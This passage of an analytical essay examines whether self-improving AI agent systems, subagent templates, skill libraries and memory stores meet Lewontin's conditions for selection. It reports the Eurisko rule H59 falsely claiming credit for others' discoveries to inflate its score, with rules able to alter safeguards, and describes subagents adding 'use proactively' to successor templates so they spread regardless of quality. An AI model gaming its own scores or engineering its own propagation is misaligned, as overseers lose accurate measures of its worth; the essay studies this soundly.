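A system could have all five properties on the list without natural selection among its parts. Launching instances from a fixed template creates no lineage, and a prompt that stays on disk persists without having offspring. The list doesn't require that the same things that vary also leave different numbers of copies. Access to the outside environment affects how much harm a system could do more than it affects whether its parts evolve. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records for prompts, memories and tool libraries, which would be very useful for checking whether a system meets the missing requirement.

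Some newer harnesses keep more than one version. *Harness Continual Learning* (August 2026), for example, has the model propose a candidate harness and keeps it separate from the one in use. An evaluator accepts the candidate only if it is valid, improves on current tasks and retains abilities that were reliable before. Two versions exist during the test, but only one has successors.

*Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness that turns repeated patterns of coordination into stored subagent specifications. The harness also records a version for each edit, so the system can restore earlier ones. Suppose version 3 replaces version 2 and works badly, so the system restores version 2 and edits it to make version 4. Version 2 now has two offspring and version 3 has none. Restoring earlier versions can therefore create differences in reproduction, though only after something has gone wrong.

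### Keeping every version: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine branches constantly. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with tests, because such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems.

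Their system starts with one coding agent, consisting of a fixed language model and a program that gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

1. A fixed procedure picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
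4. The system tests the child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The parent stays in the archive and can reproduce again. An agent's chance of being picked to reproduce rises with its test score and falls with the number of children it already has, but never reaches zero.

All three of Lewontin's conditions hold here. The agents' programs differ, children inherit most of their parents' code, and programs that score better tend to have more children. The archive never deletes an agent, so any differences in fitness among its members come from how many children they have.

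The best of 80 new agents solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The original agent scored about the same on both, so the best agent's higher score on the sample probably reflects luck or adaptation to those tasks. With 50 tasks, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, and picking the best of many agents favors the lucky ones.

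The improvements were in the agents' programs, not in the language model. For instance, later agents could view selected lines of a file and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, against 19.0% for the original program with that model. The inherited changes were therefore useful even with a model that had played no part in the agents' evolution.

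Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with each of two components removed separately. In one comparison, the original agent made all the modifications, so improved agents couldn't use their new abilities to make better children. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version. A bad change then made later improvements harder because the system couldn't return to an earlier agent. The full system did better than both on both benchmarks.

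The run without an archive is closest to a test of differential reproduction, since it turns a branching tree of agents into a single line. But it also removes the chance to recover from mistakes, which would be useful even if the system chose parents at random. To isolate selection, a run would need to keep the archive but choose parents without regard to their scores. The run in which only the original agent made modifications doesn't isolate selection either, because agents could still vary, inherit code and differ in their number of children. Its slower progress suggests that inheriting the ability to make good modifications helps.

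An agent's own score can also be a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Along the line leading to the best SWE-bench agent, performance fell below the parent's at iterations 4 and 56, yet later descendants surpassed all their predecessors. Harris defines a "lineage exponent" for long-run success as the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness of an agent's descendants. If the average number of children per member of a line is one in the first generation and four in each of the next two, the line grows 16-fold. A line that averages two each time grows only eightfold, despite its better start. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by a measure for whole clades, each consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants.

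### Subagents that write their successors' templates

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine write their own successors, but they can't change the procedure that chooses parents or maintains the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents relaxes part of this restriction by making the procedure for modifying agents editable as well. The fourth design also lets subagents influence how many successors the system launches.

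A subagent could influence how often its successors are launched, even without permission to launch subagents itself. Claude Code chooses templates by their descriptions, and Anthropic advises users who want Claude to delegate more readily to include phrases such as "use proactively" in the description. A subagent that writes its successor's template could add that phrase. If later subagents copy it into the templates they write, the number of launches depends on a heritable trait.

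Variation and differential fitness are easy to obtain in this design, but heritability isn't assured. A subagent that designs a successor from scratch may pass on nothing from the template that made it successful. Harris shows that when each program in a line designs exactly one successor, fitness can follow any pattern from one program to the next, including a steady decline toward zero.

Harris's remedy is η-locking, which requires every AI to have at least a fixed probability η, however small, of starting a line of descendants just like itself. If fitness also has an upper bound, Harris proves that the population's fitness converges on the highest value it can reach. The simplest way to make templates heritable is to have each subagent edit a copy of its own template instead of writing a new one. To add locking, the system could sometimes save an exact copy that all later subagents in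 that line must pass on unchanged. But Harris's result assumes that humans control the fitness function. When subagents can influence their own numbers, the templates that spread may be those whose subagents cause the most launches, whether or not they do the work well.

| Design | Variation | Heritability | Differential fitness | Change that supplies what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template, with subagents discarded | Yes, between runs | No, because no subagent is another's parent | No, because none has offspring | Start new subagents from the separate notes or contexts of earlier ones, favoring those that did well |
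| Running subagent forked with its context | Yes, once the forks diverge | Yes, through the copied conversation | No, if forks cannot fork | Let forks fork, and fork the better ones more often |
| Template rewritten in place after successful runs | Only between successive versions | Yes, if the rewriting keeps most of the text | No, because each version has one successor | Keep old versions and make more new ones from those that work better |
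| Subagents write their successors' templates and influence how many the system launches | Yes | Only if successors resemble their authors | Yes, if the influence depends on heritable traits | Have each subagent edit a copy of its own template |

### When the score and the number of copies differ

A template's fitness depends on how many copies it leaves. Any score an orchestrator gives a template affects its fitness only if something in the system uses that score to decide what to copy.

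Suppose the research system has two patent templates. Template A, described as "searches patent filings", succeeds at 80% of its tasks. Template B, described as "use proactively for any question about companies, products or technology", succeeds at 60%. The system records both success rates on a dashboard, but the orchestrator chooses templates by description alone. In one week it launches A 20 times and B 80 times. To learn from recent runs, the system ends the week by making one lightly edited copy of a template for every 20 times it was launched, so A leaves one copy and B leaves four. It then retires the originals.

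If the system made copies in proportion to the success rates, A's share would rise from 50% to 57%, and the average success rate from 70% to 71.4%. Instead, A's share falls to 20%, and the average success rate falls to 64% if the edits don't change how well the templates work. Anyone who treated the dashboard as a measure of fitness would predict the wrong direction of change.

Lewontin's conditions hold throughout, but selection favors template B's broad description. B's lower success rate spreads only because it happened to come with that description, just as British spelling spread because it happened to be in the template that found the best sources. Rewarding the total number of successes wouldn't fix this, because B has 48 successes and A has 16. The system would need to compare the templates on the same tasks and use the result to decide which one to copy.

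If two templates in Claude Code have the same name, the program uses the one from the location with higher priority, and an organization's central settings have the highest priority. A template there will displace one of the same name in a project folder, even if the project's template scores higher.

The Darwin Gödel Machine does use scores to choose parents, but even there the agent with the best score isn't necessarily the fittest. In a simplified version of its rule, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 10, while one that scores 20% and has none gets 20, so the weaker agent is twice as likely to reproduce next. If the two entered the archive together, the stronger one would in the long run have only about 1.6 times as many children, although its score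 is 2.5 times as high. Zhang and colleagues deliberately favor agents with fewer children so that the system explores lines it would otherwise neglect. To measure selection here, an auditor has to put the actual numbers of children into the Price equation rather than the scores.

### Whether a deliberate choice is still selection

In several of these designs, a model or an engineer decides which subagents or templates to copy. On Godfrey-Smith's view of artificial selection, this can still satisfy Lewontin's conditions, with the orchestrator as part of a template's environment. Harris similarly calls his theory "agnostic" about how fitness is determined, and allows it to be based on either performance on objective tasks or human judgment.

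A chooser can change the criterion for copying subagents at any time, which makes future selection harder to predict, but the later versions of Lewontin's conditions don't require a trait to stay advantageous.

A process with a deliberate chooser can still fail the conditions in other ways. If an engineer picks templates without regard to any heritable difference between them, the resulting changes are drift. If the engineer studies the most successful template and then writes an unrelated one, the new template may resemble the old one too little to count as its offspring and satisfy heredity, even though the engineer learned from the old one.

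How much selection explains also depends on whether the same process writes new versions and chooses what to keep. In Continual Harness, the Refiner does both, so nearly all the improvement comes from its rewriting. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents write the variants and a separate procedure selects which ones become parents. That procedure has real alternatives to choose from, but selection doesn't explain all the improvement, because the agents still design their children with a purpose.

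## Caching successful routines and memories

Storing routines that worked lets an AI system improve without training, because later subagents can reuse them instead of reinventing them. Whether selection can act on the stored entries depends mainly on where new entries come from.

### The life of a stored routine

When the patent subagent's table-extracting script works, the system saves it in the skill library and indexes it so that other subagents can find it. In Anthropic's Agent Skills format, according to *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), an agent first sees only each skill's name and description, and opens the full file if it judges the skill relevant. In other stores, the software converts the new task and every stored task into lists of numbers, then puts the few entries with the most similar lists into the subagent's context.

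A retrieved copy of the script leaves no descendants, and fixing a fault in the stored version changes that version without creating another. The script has offspring only if a subagent adapts it, say for handwritten filings, and saves the new version beside the old one.

The system may eventually delete the script, perhaps because no subagent has used it for months or because the tasks it helps with have started to fail.

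### From a sieve to a population

A library that only deletes its least used entries filters them but doesn't reproduce them. Subagents can add new variants by writing routines from scratch, but this is more like immigration than birth. A heavily used entry has no more influence on the new routines than an ignored one, so its features don't spread.

This changes once subagents use the entries they retrieve as models for new ones. An entry that they retrieve 100 times has ten times as many chances to shape a new entry as one they retrieve ten times. If a fixed fraction of uses adds an adapted version to the library, each entry leaves descendants in proportion to its use, and the descendants inherit most of its text. The library then meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the system shows subagents similar past work and saves what they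 produce.

But an entry can be retrieved often without being useful. In the following example, the research system has four routines and creates new entries by one of two rules.

| Routine | Minutes saved per use | Uses in a month | Total minutes saved | New entries at one per 10 uses | New entries at one per 100 minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs tables from damaged scans | 30 | 10 | 300 | 1 | 3 |
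| Aligns the claims of translated filings | 20 | 20 | 400 | 2 | 4 |
| Matches subsidiaries to parent companies | 10 | 30 | 300 | 3 | 3 |
| Converts dates to a single format | 2 | 100 | 200 | 10 | 2 |

The four routines save 15.5 minutes per use on average, counting each routine once. If the system deleted the two least used, the average would fall to 6 minutes. Suppose instead that one use in ten produces a new entry, which saves as much time as the routine it was copied from, and that the system retires the originals at the end of the month. Ten of the 16 new entries are date converters, although the original date converter saved the least time both per use and in total. The average falls to 7.5 minutes, so the selection term in the Price equation is −8 minutes.

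Revising the routines may not make up for this. If every new entry saved 3 minutes more than the entry it was based on, the average would still fall to 10.5 minutes, even though every line of descent had improved. If the number of new entries depended on the total time saved, the average would rise to 17 minutes without any revision.

The date converter isn't a bad routine, and the system does need it 100 times a month. One copy would have been enough, though.

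### Eurisko and the rule that took credit

Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program he designed at Stanford to discover new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb. The program, also called Eurisko, kept a library of rules that could rewrite one another. Each rule was a record with many fields. One held its Worth, a score of up to 1,000 for how useful it had been, and another named its creator, which could be a person or another rule. When several rules suited a task, a higher Worth was one factor that could give a rule priority.

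Rules in Eurisko could have offspring. One rule was to generalize any operator that the program had often used successfully. This led the program to a rule called H12, and another rule made a variant of H12 by changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. The variant passed its preliminary test of relevance much more often than H12 did, but it was not truly relevant any more often. Eurisko eliminated the variant and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of these rules and a variant of another stayed in the library permanently.

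H12's variant differed from it, resembled it closely, and existed because the program had used H12 so often. Eurisko's library could therefore meet all three conditions. Lenat took years to reach this point because the early rules contained blocks of code that could run to more than a page, and altering them almost always produced something useless. After he divided the rules into more fields, the average block shrank from 60 lines to 3, and a high percentage of the altered rules were valuable.

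One of the first rules that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see why at first, but on closer monitoring he found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, gives a slightly different version, in which the rule searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and entered its name as their creator. Since rules could alter any safeguard in the ordinary code, Lenat eventually moved a small part of the program to where they could not change it.

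H59 differed from other rules, and the difference raised its score, but neither account mentions any descendants. The conjectures that carried its name would have been the same without it, except for the signature, so they were not its offspring. As far as the accounts go, H59 gained rank but did not reproduce. An auditor who reconstructed family trees from the creator fields would have wrongly counted it among the most prolific rules in the library.

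H59's high rank could have led to real offspring, because it probably made the program run H59 more often, and the rule about frequently used operators might then have picked H59 to generalize. If a variant had kept the trick, it would have gained Worth in the same way, and selection would have favored rules that received credit for other rules' work.

Lewontin's 1970 wording also counts survival towards fitness, so H59 might have been fitter if its Worth protected it from deletion. That protection would have been limited, because when Eurisko was designing fleets for a war game, Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours of machine time, removed rules he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. The fleet won a national tournament in 1981, and Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit.

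Another rule did affect its own survival directly. The rule was that all the rules Eurisko had created were terrible and should be deleted. Eurisko happened to delete this rule among the first, which solved the problem.

### When more rules make a system slower

A stored rule can be correct and still not be worth keeping. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, stated that for a problem solver called PRODIGY, the total benefit of applying learned rules must outweigh the total computation spent checking whether they apply. PRODIGY checked all its rules at every step of a search, so it could become slower as it learned more of them, which researchers call the utility problem.

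Francis and Ram (1994), in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, work out when it occurs. Suppose a program without learned rules examines C states on the way to a solution and spends a time R on each. Learned rules reduce the number of states to C′, but checking them adds a time M to each. The program becomes slower if

C′M > (C − C′)R.

For instance, suppose the rules cut the search from 1,000 states to 100, with 1 millisecond of ordinary work per state, which saves 900 milliseconds. If checking one rule takes a hundredth of a millisecond, checking 900 rules at each of 100 states uses up the whole saving. A case-based system retrieves one past solution at the start and then adapts it, so it searches its memory only once. With the same numbers, it could store 90,000 cases before retrieval used up the saving. An agent that searches its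 memory once per task can therefore benefit from a much larger store than one that searches it at every step.

Learning even a few rules can slow a system down. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) describes this problem in Soar, a system that turns the solution of each subproblem into a new rule, called a chunk. On a magic-square puzzle, learning five chunks cut the number of actions to less than a sixth, but the time per action rose 25-fold, so the puzzle took four times as long. Tambe and colleagues found only four such tasks among several dozen.

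Large numbers of rules don't always cause a slowdown either. Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) had a Soar program solve 200 problems about getting messages to the right people in an organization. It learned 10,112 chunks, and the amount of matching work per decision did not grow. The time per decision rose from 1.28 seconds to about 1.75, and Doorenbos and colleagues could not identify why, but the program needed far fewer decisions for the later problems.

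Soar's chunks also show how a successful rule can have few successors. Soar builds a chunk only when it gets stuck and has to solve a subproblem. Once a chunk supplies the answer, Soar no longer gets stuck there and doesn't learn another. In one part of the message program, a single chunk from the first problem handled every later case, so the program never built a second. A chunk may still contribute to chunks for larger problems, but using it doesn't multiply it the way retrieval multiplied the date converter.

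Markovitch and Scott found in *The Role of Forgetting in Learning* that most of what their program learned had negative value, although it was correct and came from solving similar problems. An item's value also depended on what else the program knew, and deleting items at random sometimes improved performance substantially. In Lewontin's terms, the other items are part of each item's environment. But random deletion doesn't favor any type of item, so a store can improve after deletions without selection among its items. Deleting the least-used items has a different weakness, because it would keep a rule that applies often even if checking the rule takes more computation than it saves.

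Language-model agents more often have trouble finding the right entry. *Lost in Implicit Routing* cites a count of publicly listed skills that rose from 2,179 in mid-January 2026 to 40,285 less than three weeks later. In its own experiment, agents loaded 73.6% of the skills they needed when the library contained no irrelevant ones, and 27.4% after the experimenters added 1,000 irrelevant ones. In about half of the runs with the larger library, the agents loaded no skill at all. When the same models only had to choose skills from the full library, they found 73.9% of the right ones, so they could recognize a relevant skill but often failed to look for it while working on something else.

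In other experiments, the drop came at different library sizes. *Skill-Use* (2026) found it between one skill and ten, with little further change up to 30, and the usual failure was again to use no skill. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found a sharp decline beyond about 50 to 100 skills. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), accuracy in that experiment was 92% with 64 skills and 64% with 256. The retrieval method also matters. In *SkillOps* (2026), as the library grew from 200 skills to 2,000, the success rate fell from 42.7% to 35.9% with one method and rose from 42.7% to 49.0% with another.

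*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* recommends merging skills that are too similar, because models confuse them. Since a routine's descendants are similar, a routine that leaves many of them may crowd the library with near-duplicates and make every entry harder to find, including its own descendants.

### Agents that imitate their records

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on inheritance in a memory store. The study tested one agent that writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on networked devices. Each memory record paired a past task with the agent's response. For each new task, the system retrieved the most similar records (one to four, depending on the agent) and showed them to the model as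 examples.

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding new records to an agent's memory. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and then worked through between 1,200 and about 2,400 tasks. The strictest rule simulated a careful human reviewer by comparing each response with the known correct answer.

| Rule for adding records | Success on hospital records | Success on driving | Success on network attacks |
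|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add what passes the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding everything to memory gave the hospital agent about 24 times as many records but made it perform worse. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to "experience-following". The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's response resembled the old response, including any mistakes.

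That correlation alone doesn't establish inheritance, because two similar traffic situations call for similar paths whether or not the driver has seen the earlier one. In a more convincing experiment, Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same examples for the driving agent but replaced its own stored responses with the correct paths. The agent immediately did better. When the system added every response to memory, the gap between the two versions widened over time, as would happen if errors were passing from record to record. In a separate run, noise in the initial records caused performance to drop rapidly within 500 tasks. Changing the earlier record changes the later response, as the parenthood test requires.

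The store that never adds records has no reproduction, so it fails Lewontin's conditions. The other three very likely meet them. Records differ, new records resemble the ones the agent retrieved, and a record retrieved often has more chances to leave offspring. The driving agent has the clearest lineages because it retrieves only one record per task. When the system adds everything, a bad record leaves as many offspring as a good one retrieved equally often. With the strict check, a record that leads the agent into error leaves fewer offspring, so selection works against heritable mistakes.

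Xiong and colleagues did not count the records' descendants, so it is harder to say how much of the improvement came from selection. A larger collection of correct examples would help even if no record had influenced another. One could separate the two effects by filling a store with correct responses from an agent without memory and comparing the results.

They also tested two ways of deleting records. One removes any record that the system has rarely retrieved over a recent period. The other removes a record only if the system has retrieved it more than a set number of times and the tasks it served as an example for went badly on average, so it never removes an unused record, however useless.

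With the strict check, deletion by use cut the hospital agent's store from 1,012 records to 302 and left its accuracy almost unchanged. Deletion by results kept 784 records and raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%. Combining the two rules kept 248 records and raised accuracy to 42.9%. (The printed formula for the combination would delete only records that fail both tests, but the combined store was smaller than the store either rule produced alone, which suggests that failing one test was enough.) The quality of the scores mattered a great deal. When a language model did the scoring, deletion by results lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

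The records that deletion by results removed from the hospital agent's store had matched tasks about as closely as other records did, but the agent's responses resembled them much less. They were, in effect, parents whose offspring didn't take after them. Removing them should make inheritance in the remaining store more reliable, although Xiong and colleagues present the deletion only as a gain in performance.

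A further test limited the hospital agent to 100 records. After each task, the system deleted rarely used records and then, if the store was still too full, the one with the worst average results. The agent still did much better than with its original 100 records. This store has births, deaths and a nearly constant size, so it is quite close to the Moran model, except that in the Moran model the individual that dies is picked at random.

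Memories can also make an agent less likely to imitate the behavior they record. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) had agents extract memories from their own decisions and then replayed those decisions with the memories present. Among memories of both successes and failures, some made the original action more likely and others made it less likely. A warning not to repeat an action should make it less likely. But if later entries record the opposite of what earlier ones did, the slope of offspring on parents is negative, and frequent retrieval of an entry makes the behavior it came from less likely.

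### Errors that last and errors that multiply

A false memory entry can cause errors for a long time without having any offspring. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of a long-dialogue agent. At the end, 80% of the distorted facts and 65% of the omissions remained. Distortions led to wrong answers in 45% of cases, compared with 2% in the controls, and nearly all of these wrong answers quoted the distorted record. When asked to diagnose such failures without being told that the answer was wrong, the model found no fault in two thirds of them.

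*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation from reproduction, which matters for selection. An error propagates when it affects what an agent does, and it reproduces when the agent's later experience leads the system to write the error's influence into a new memory. Most of the distortions planted in *MemDoctor* survived, and many propagated, but they would count as reproducing only if they led to new entries with the same error.

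Rewriting can both create errors and preserve them. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that repeated rounds of extracting and merging memories increasingly changed the recorded timing of events and whether they were recorded as planned, uncertain or realized. When two models later retrieved invalid memories, they gave false answers in 100% and 96.2% of cases. *KEEPER* (2026) describes how a claim that is already wrong passes intact through repeated rewriting. If each version replaces the last, the error has one successor at a time and no advantage over competing entries. It starts to spread through a memory store only if several new entries draw on it.

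To find out whether this has happened, an auditor needs to know which entries were in a subagent's context when it wrote a new one. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) uses a causal model to trace errors from one turn of a conversation to the next, and finds that their persistence varies with the category of memory. Logging every retrieval from the store would make such tracing much easier.

The auditor also needs the entries that failed. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that shared memories pass through explicit approval, and that rejected and superseded entries remain open to inspection alongside approved ones. Approval is only a filter until subagents start modeling new entries on the approved ones. Once they do, measuring selection requires the rejected entries, because the Price equation also counts parents without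 offspring. In the earlier example of four subagents with different retry settings, leaving out the one with no offspring would shrink the selection term under exact copying from 0.5 to about 0.17.

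## Learning in the weights: competition between parts of a network

A memory store consists of separate entries, so an auditor can see when the system adds one. A neural network has no obvious births, because ordinary training only adjusts the weights it already has. Researchers still often describe training as selection, in which features, neurons or strategies compete and the fittest survive. For one simple kind of learning, the equations of training and selection are identical, but they describe only how the competitors' shares change, not where new individuals come from.

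### From gradients to the replicator equation

The loss measures a network's error during training, and the gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new examples.

The replicator equation is the continuous-time version of the replicator dynamics. If type i makes up a share p_i of a population and has payoff r_i, its share changes at the rate

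dp_i/dt = p_i(r_i − J),

where J is the average payoff, Σ p_j r_j. Types with above-average payoffs grow, and a type with a share of zero stays at zero.

Now take a learner that chooses among several options, such as which of three databases to search. It keeps a score y_i for each option, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(y_i) / Σ_j e^(y_j).

Language models choose tokens in the same way when the temperature is 1. If the learner changes each score at a rate g_i, the probabilities change at the rate

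dp_i/dt = p_i(g_i − Σ_j p_j g_j).

The learning rule determines g_i. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, work it out for two kinds of gradient. A learner that wants to raise J can follow the ordinary gradient, which measures how J responds to each score. A small increase in y_i raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_j at the rate p_i p_j. The effect on J is therefore p_i r_i − p_i Σ_j p_j r_j, so

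g_i = p_i(r_i − J).

The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix with p_i(1 − p_i) on its diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere. Since the ordinary gradient is this same matrix times the list of payoffs, multiplying by the inverse gives back the payoffs, so g_i = r_i, apart from a constant that is the same for every option and doesn't affect the probabilities. Substituting this into the formula for dp_i/dt gives p_i(r_i − J), which is the replicator equation.

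With the ordinary gradient, the same substitution gives

dp_i/dt = p_i[p_i(r_i − J) − Σ_j p_j²(r_j − J)].

The extra factors of p slow down learning about rare options. Suppose the better of two options has share p and a payoff higher by D. Its share grows at a rate of Dp(1 − p) under the replicator equation and 2Dp²(1 − p)² under the ordinary gradient. The table shows how long that share takes to reach 50% when D is 1.

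| Starting share of the better option | Time under the replicator equation | Time under the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that a learner using the ordinary gradient can be slow to adapt when circumstances change. In one example, a player tries to match an opponent who chooses heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The player also has a third option that always loses. As the number of rounds increased, the player's shortfall compared with always choosing tails grew proportionally under the ordinary gradient, but stayed nearly constant under a rule equivalent to the replicator dynamics. By the time the opponent switched, the player using the ordinary gradient was choosing tails so rarely that it responded very slowly to the change.

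The two rules also differ when options are tied. Suppose three options start with shares of 40%, 20% and 40% and have payoffs of 1, 1 and 0. Under the replicator equation, the first option stays twice as common as the second while the third disappears. Under the ordinary gradient, as Barzdukas and colleagues prove, the more common of two equally good options keeps increasing its lead. By the time the third option is down to 1%, the first has about 88% and the second has fallen to 11%.

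The exact match with the replicator equation requires a separate, freely adjustable score for each option. In a neural network, the scores depend on shared weights, so changing one score usually changes others. Hennes and colleagues designed a training method for networks that uses the natural gradient at the softmax and the ordinary gradient behind it. It learned three small card games, two of them forms of poker, faster than the ordinary method.

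### A growing share without copies

The replicator equation can describe things that don't reproduce. If one savings account earns 3% interest and another earns 1%, their shares of the combined balance follow the equation exactly, with the interest rates as payoffs.

*Lotka-Volterra Competition Mechanism Embedded in a Decision-Making Method* (Niiyama, Furuhata and colleagues, 2019) describes a gambler who learns to choose among slot machines with unknown average rewards. When a machine pays x, the gambler raises its probability P by bx(1 − P), where b is a small constant, and lowers every other machine's probability by a fraction bx. Averaged over many runs, the probabilities follow the replicator equation. Niiyama and colleagues describe the worse machines as eliminated and the best one as the survivor. In simulations with ten machines, the gambler almost always ended up playing the best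 one, but the number of machines stayed at ten.

Good machines do get more plays, but even if one counted each play as an individual instead, no play would be the parent of another. The gambler's list of probabilities would work like the spreadsheet in Charbonneau's thought experiment.

Barzdukas and colleagues produced the same kind of change in language models. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on 1,500 examples from two invented characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, while Bob did the opposite. The model then answered as each character about half the time. Next, they rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labeled A, without rewarding either name, and it came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labeled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labeled B, although the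 questions were the same apart from the label. In three other models, one with 27 billion weights, accuracy also fell to zero on the label that training left out.

Alice's share roughly doubled, although nothing made a copy of Alice. The replicator equation is still useful here because it predicts which behavior will take over and predicts that the outcome depends only on payoffs during training. But the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models contain such distinct behaviors, because Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built these two in.

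### The competing circles of 2024

An influential example of competition inside a network comes from modular addition. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks to add numbers from 0 to 58, with sums wrapping around to 0 after 58, as hours do on a clock. Such networks learn to arrange the numbers in circles. A circle of frequency k places the number t at an angle of 2πkt/59, so neighbors on it need not be consecutive numbers. All 29 different circles are faintly present in the random initial weights, but usually only three to five remain after training.

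Circles that started out stronger were more likely to survive. Across 10 sets of initial weights for the numbers, each with 50 training runs, the correlation between a circle's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. When Ding and colleagues made one circle much stronger than the rest by hand, it survived nearly every time. Circles that grew faster or shrank less in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier using initial strength and early growth predicted with 83.8% accuracy whether a circle would survive.

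Ding and colleagues count both a circle's initial strength and its early growth as measures of fitness. But high initial strength is more like a large starting population, and a common species doesn't necessarily leave more offspring per individual than a rare one. Early growth is closer to what biologists mean by fitness, though when a circle grows, one pattern gets stronger and the number of patterns doesn't increase.

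The number of survivors depended on what the researchers call resources. More circles survived when the network used longer lists of numbers to represent each input. Moderate weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, reduced the number of survivors. Without weight decay, every circle survived, but the network failed on sums it hadn't been trained on. The circles also worked together. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from a trained network, it could no longer add. With two circles it still made large errors, and with three the errors nearly disappeared.

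To describe how the circles interacted, Ding and colleagues first tried a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey or competing species. These contain products such as x_i x_j, because two species affect each other more when both are common. With so many products, the equations fitted the measured changes almost perfectly but soon became unstable when used to calculate a whole trajectory. A simpler linear equation worked better:

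dx_i/dt = Σ_j a_ij x_j + b_i.

Here x_i is the strength of circle i, and the constants a_ij and b_i come from the fit. The linear equation reproduced the trajectories well even when a statistical method forced most of the constants to zero. The fit covers only the first 1,000 of 30,000 training steps, after which weight decay accounted for nearly all of the change.

The success of the linear equation is evidence against a close analogy with reproduction. In a population without immigration, a type with no members can't grow, and both the replicator and the Lotka–Volterra equations have this property. In the linear equation, however, a circle can grow from zero because of b_i or the strength of other circles. When Ding and colleagues removed every circle but one from the initial representation, gradient descent brought others back without any copies to start from, and the network ended with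 four.

In later work, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explained more of how the winning frequencies emerge. They trained a network of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23 and found that frequencies compete within each neuron. A neuron's incoming and outgoing weights start as random mixtures of all 11 possible frequencies, and training leaves it with only one. For a simplified type of neuron, they proved that the winner is the frequency that starts out strong and whose incoming and outgoing waves are already close to the right alignment. That frequency then grows exponentially faster than the others.

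This gives a plausible mechanism for the correlation that Ding and colleagues found, although the two networks have different designs. It also complicates the idea of extinction, because each neuron in the later study kept a single frequency but the 512 neurons together kept all 11. A frequency could therefore lose in most neurons and still survive in the network. He and colleagues also explain why a network may succeed on new sums long after memorizing its training examples. Weight decay gradually removes the leftover frequencies, and the network then relies on the clean ones.

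### Neurons with a population mass

Shah and Khan (2026), in *Pruning as Evolution*, build selection into training instead of looking for it there. Pruning means removing parts of a network that contribute little. They treat each neuron as a population and give it a "mass", a number that starts at 1 and multiplies the neuron's weights. Training updates the weights by gradient descent and the masses by a form of the replicator equation. A neuron's fitness is

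|∂L/∂m_i| − λm_i,

where L is the loss, m_i is the neuron's mass and λ is a small constant. The first term measures how strongly the loss responds to the neuron's mass. The second makes large masses less fit.

The first term ignores the sign, so a neuron can count as fit even if giving it more mass would sharply increase the loss. It scores as high as a neuron whose growth would reduce the loss by the same amount.

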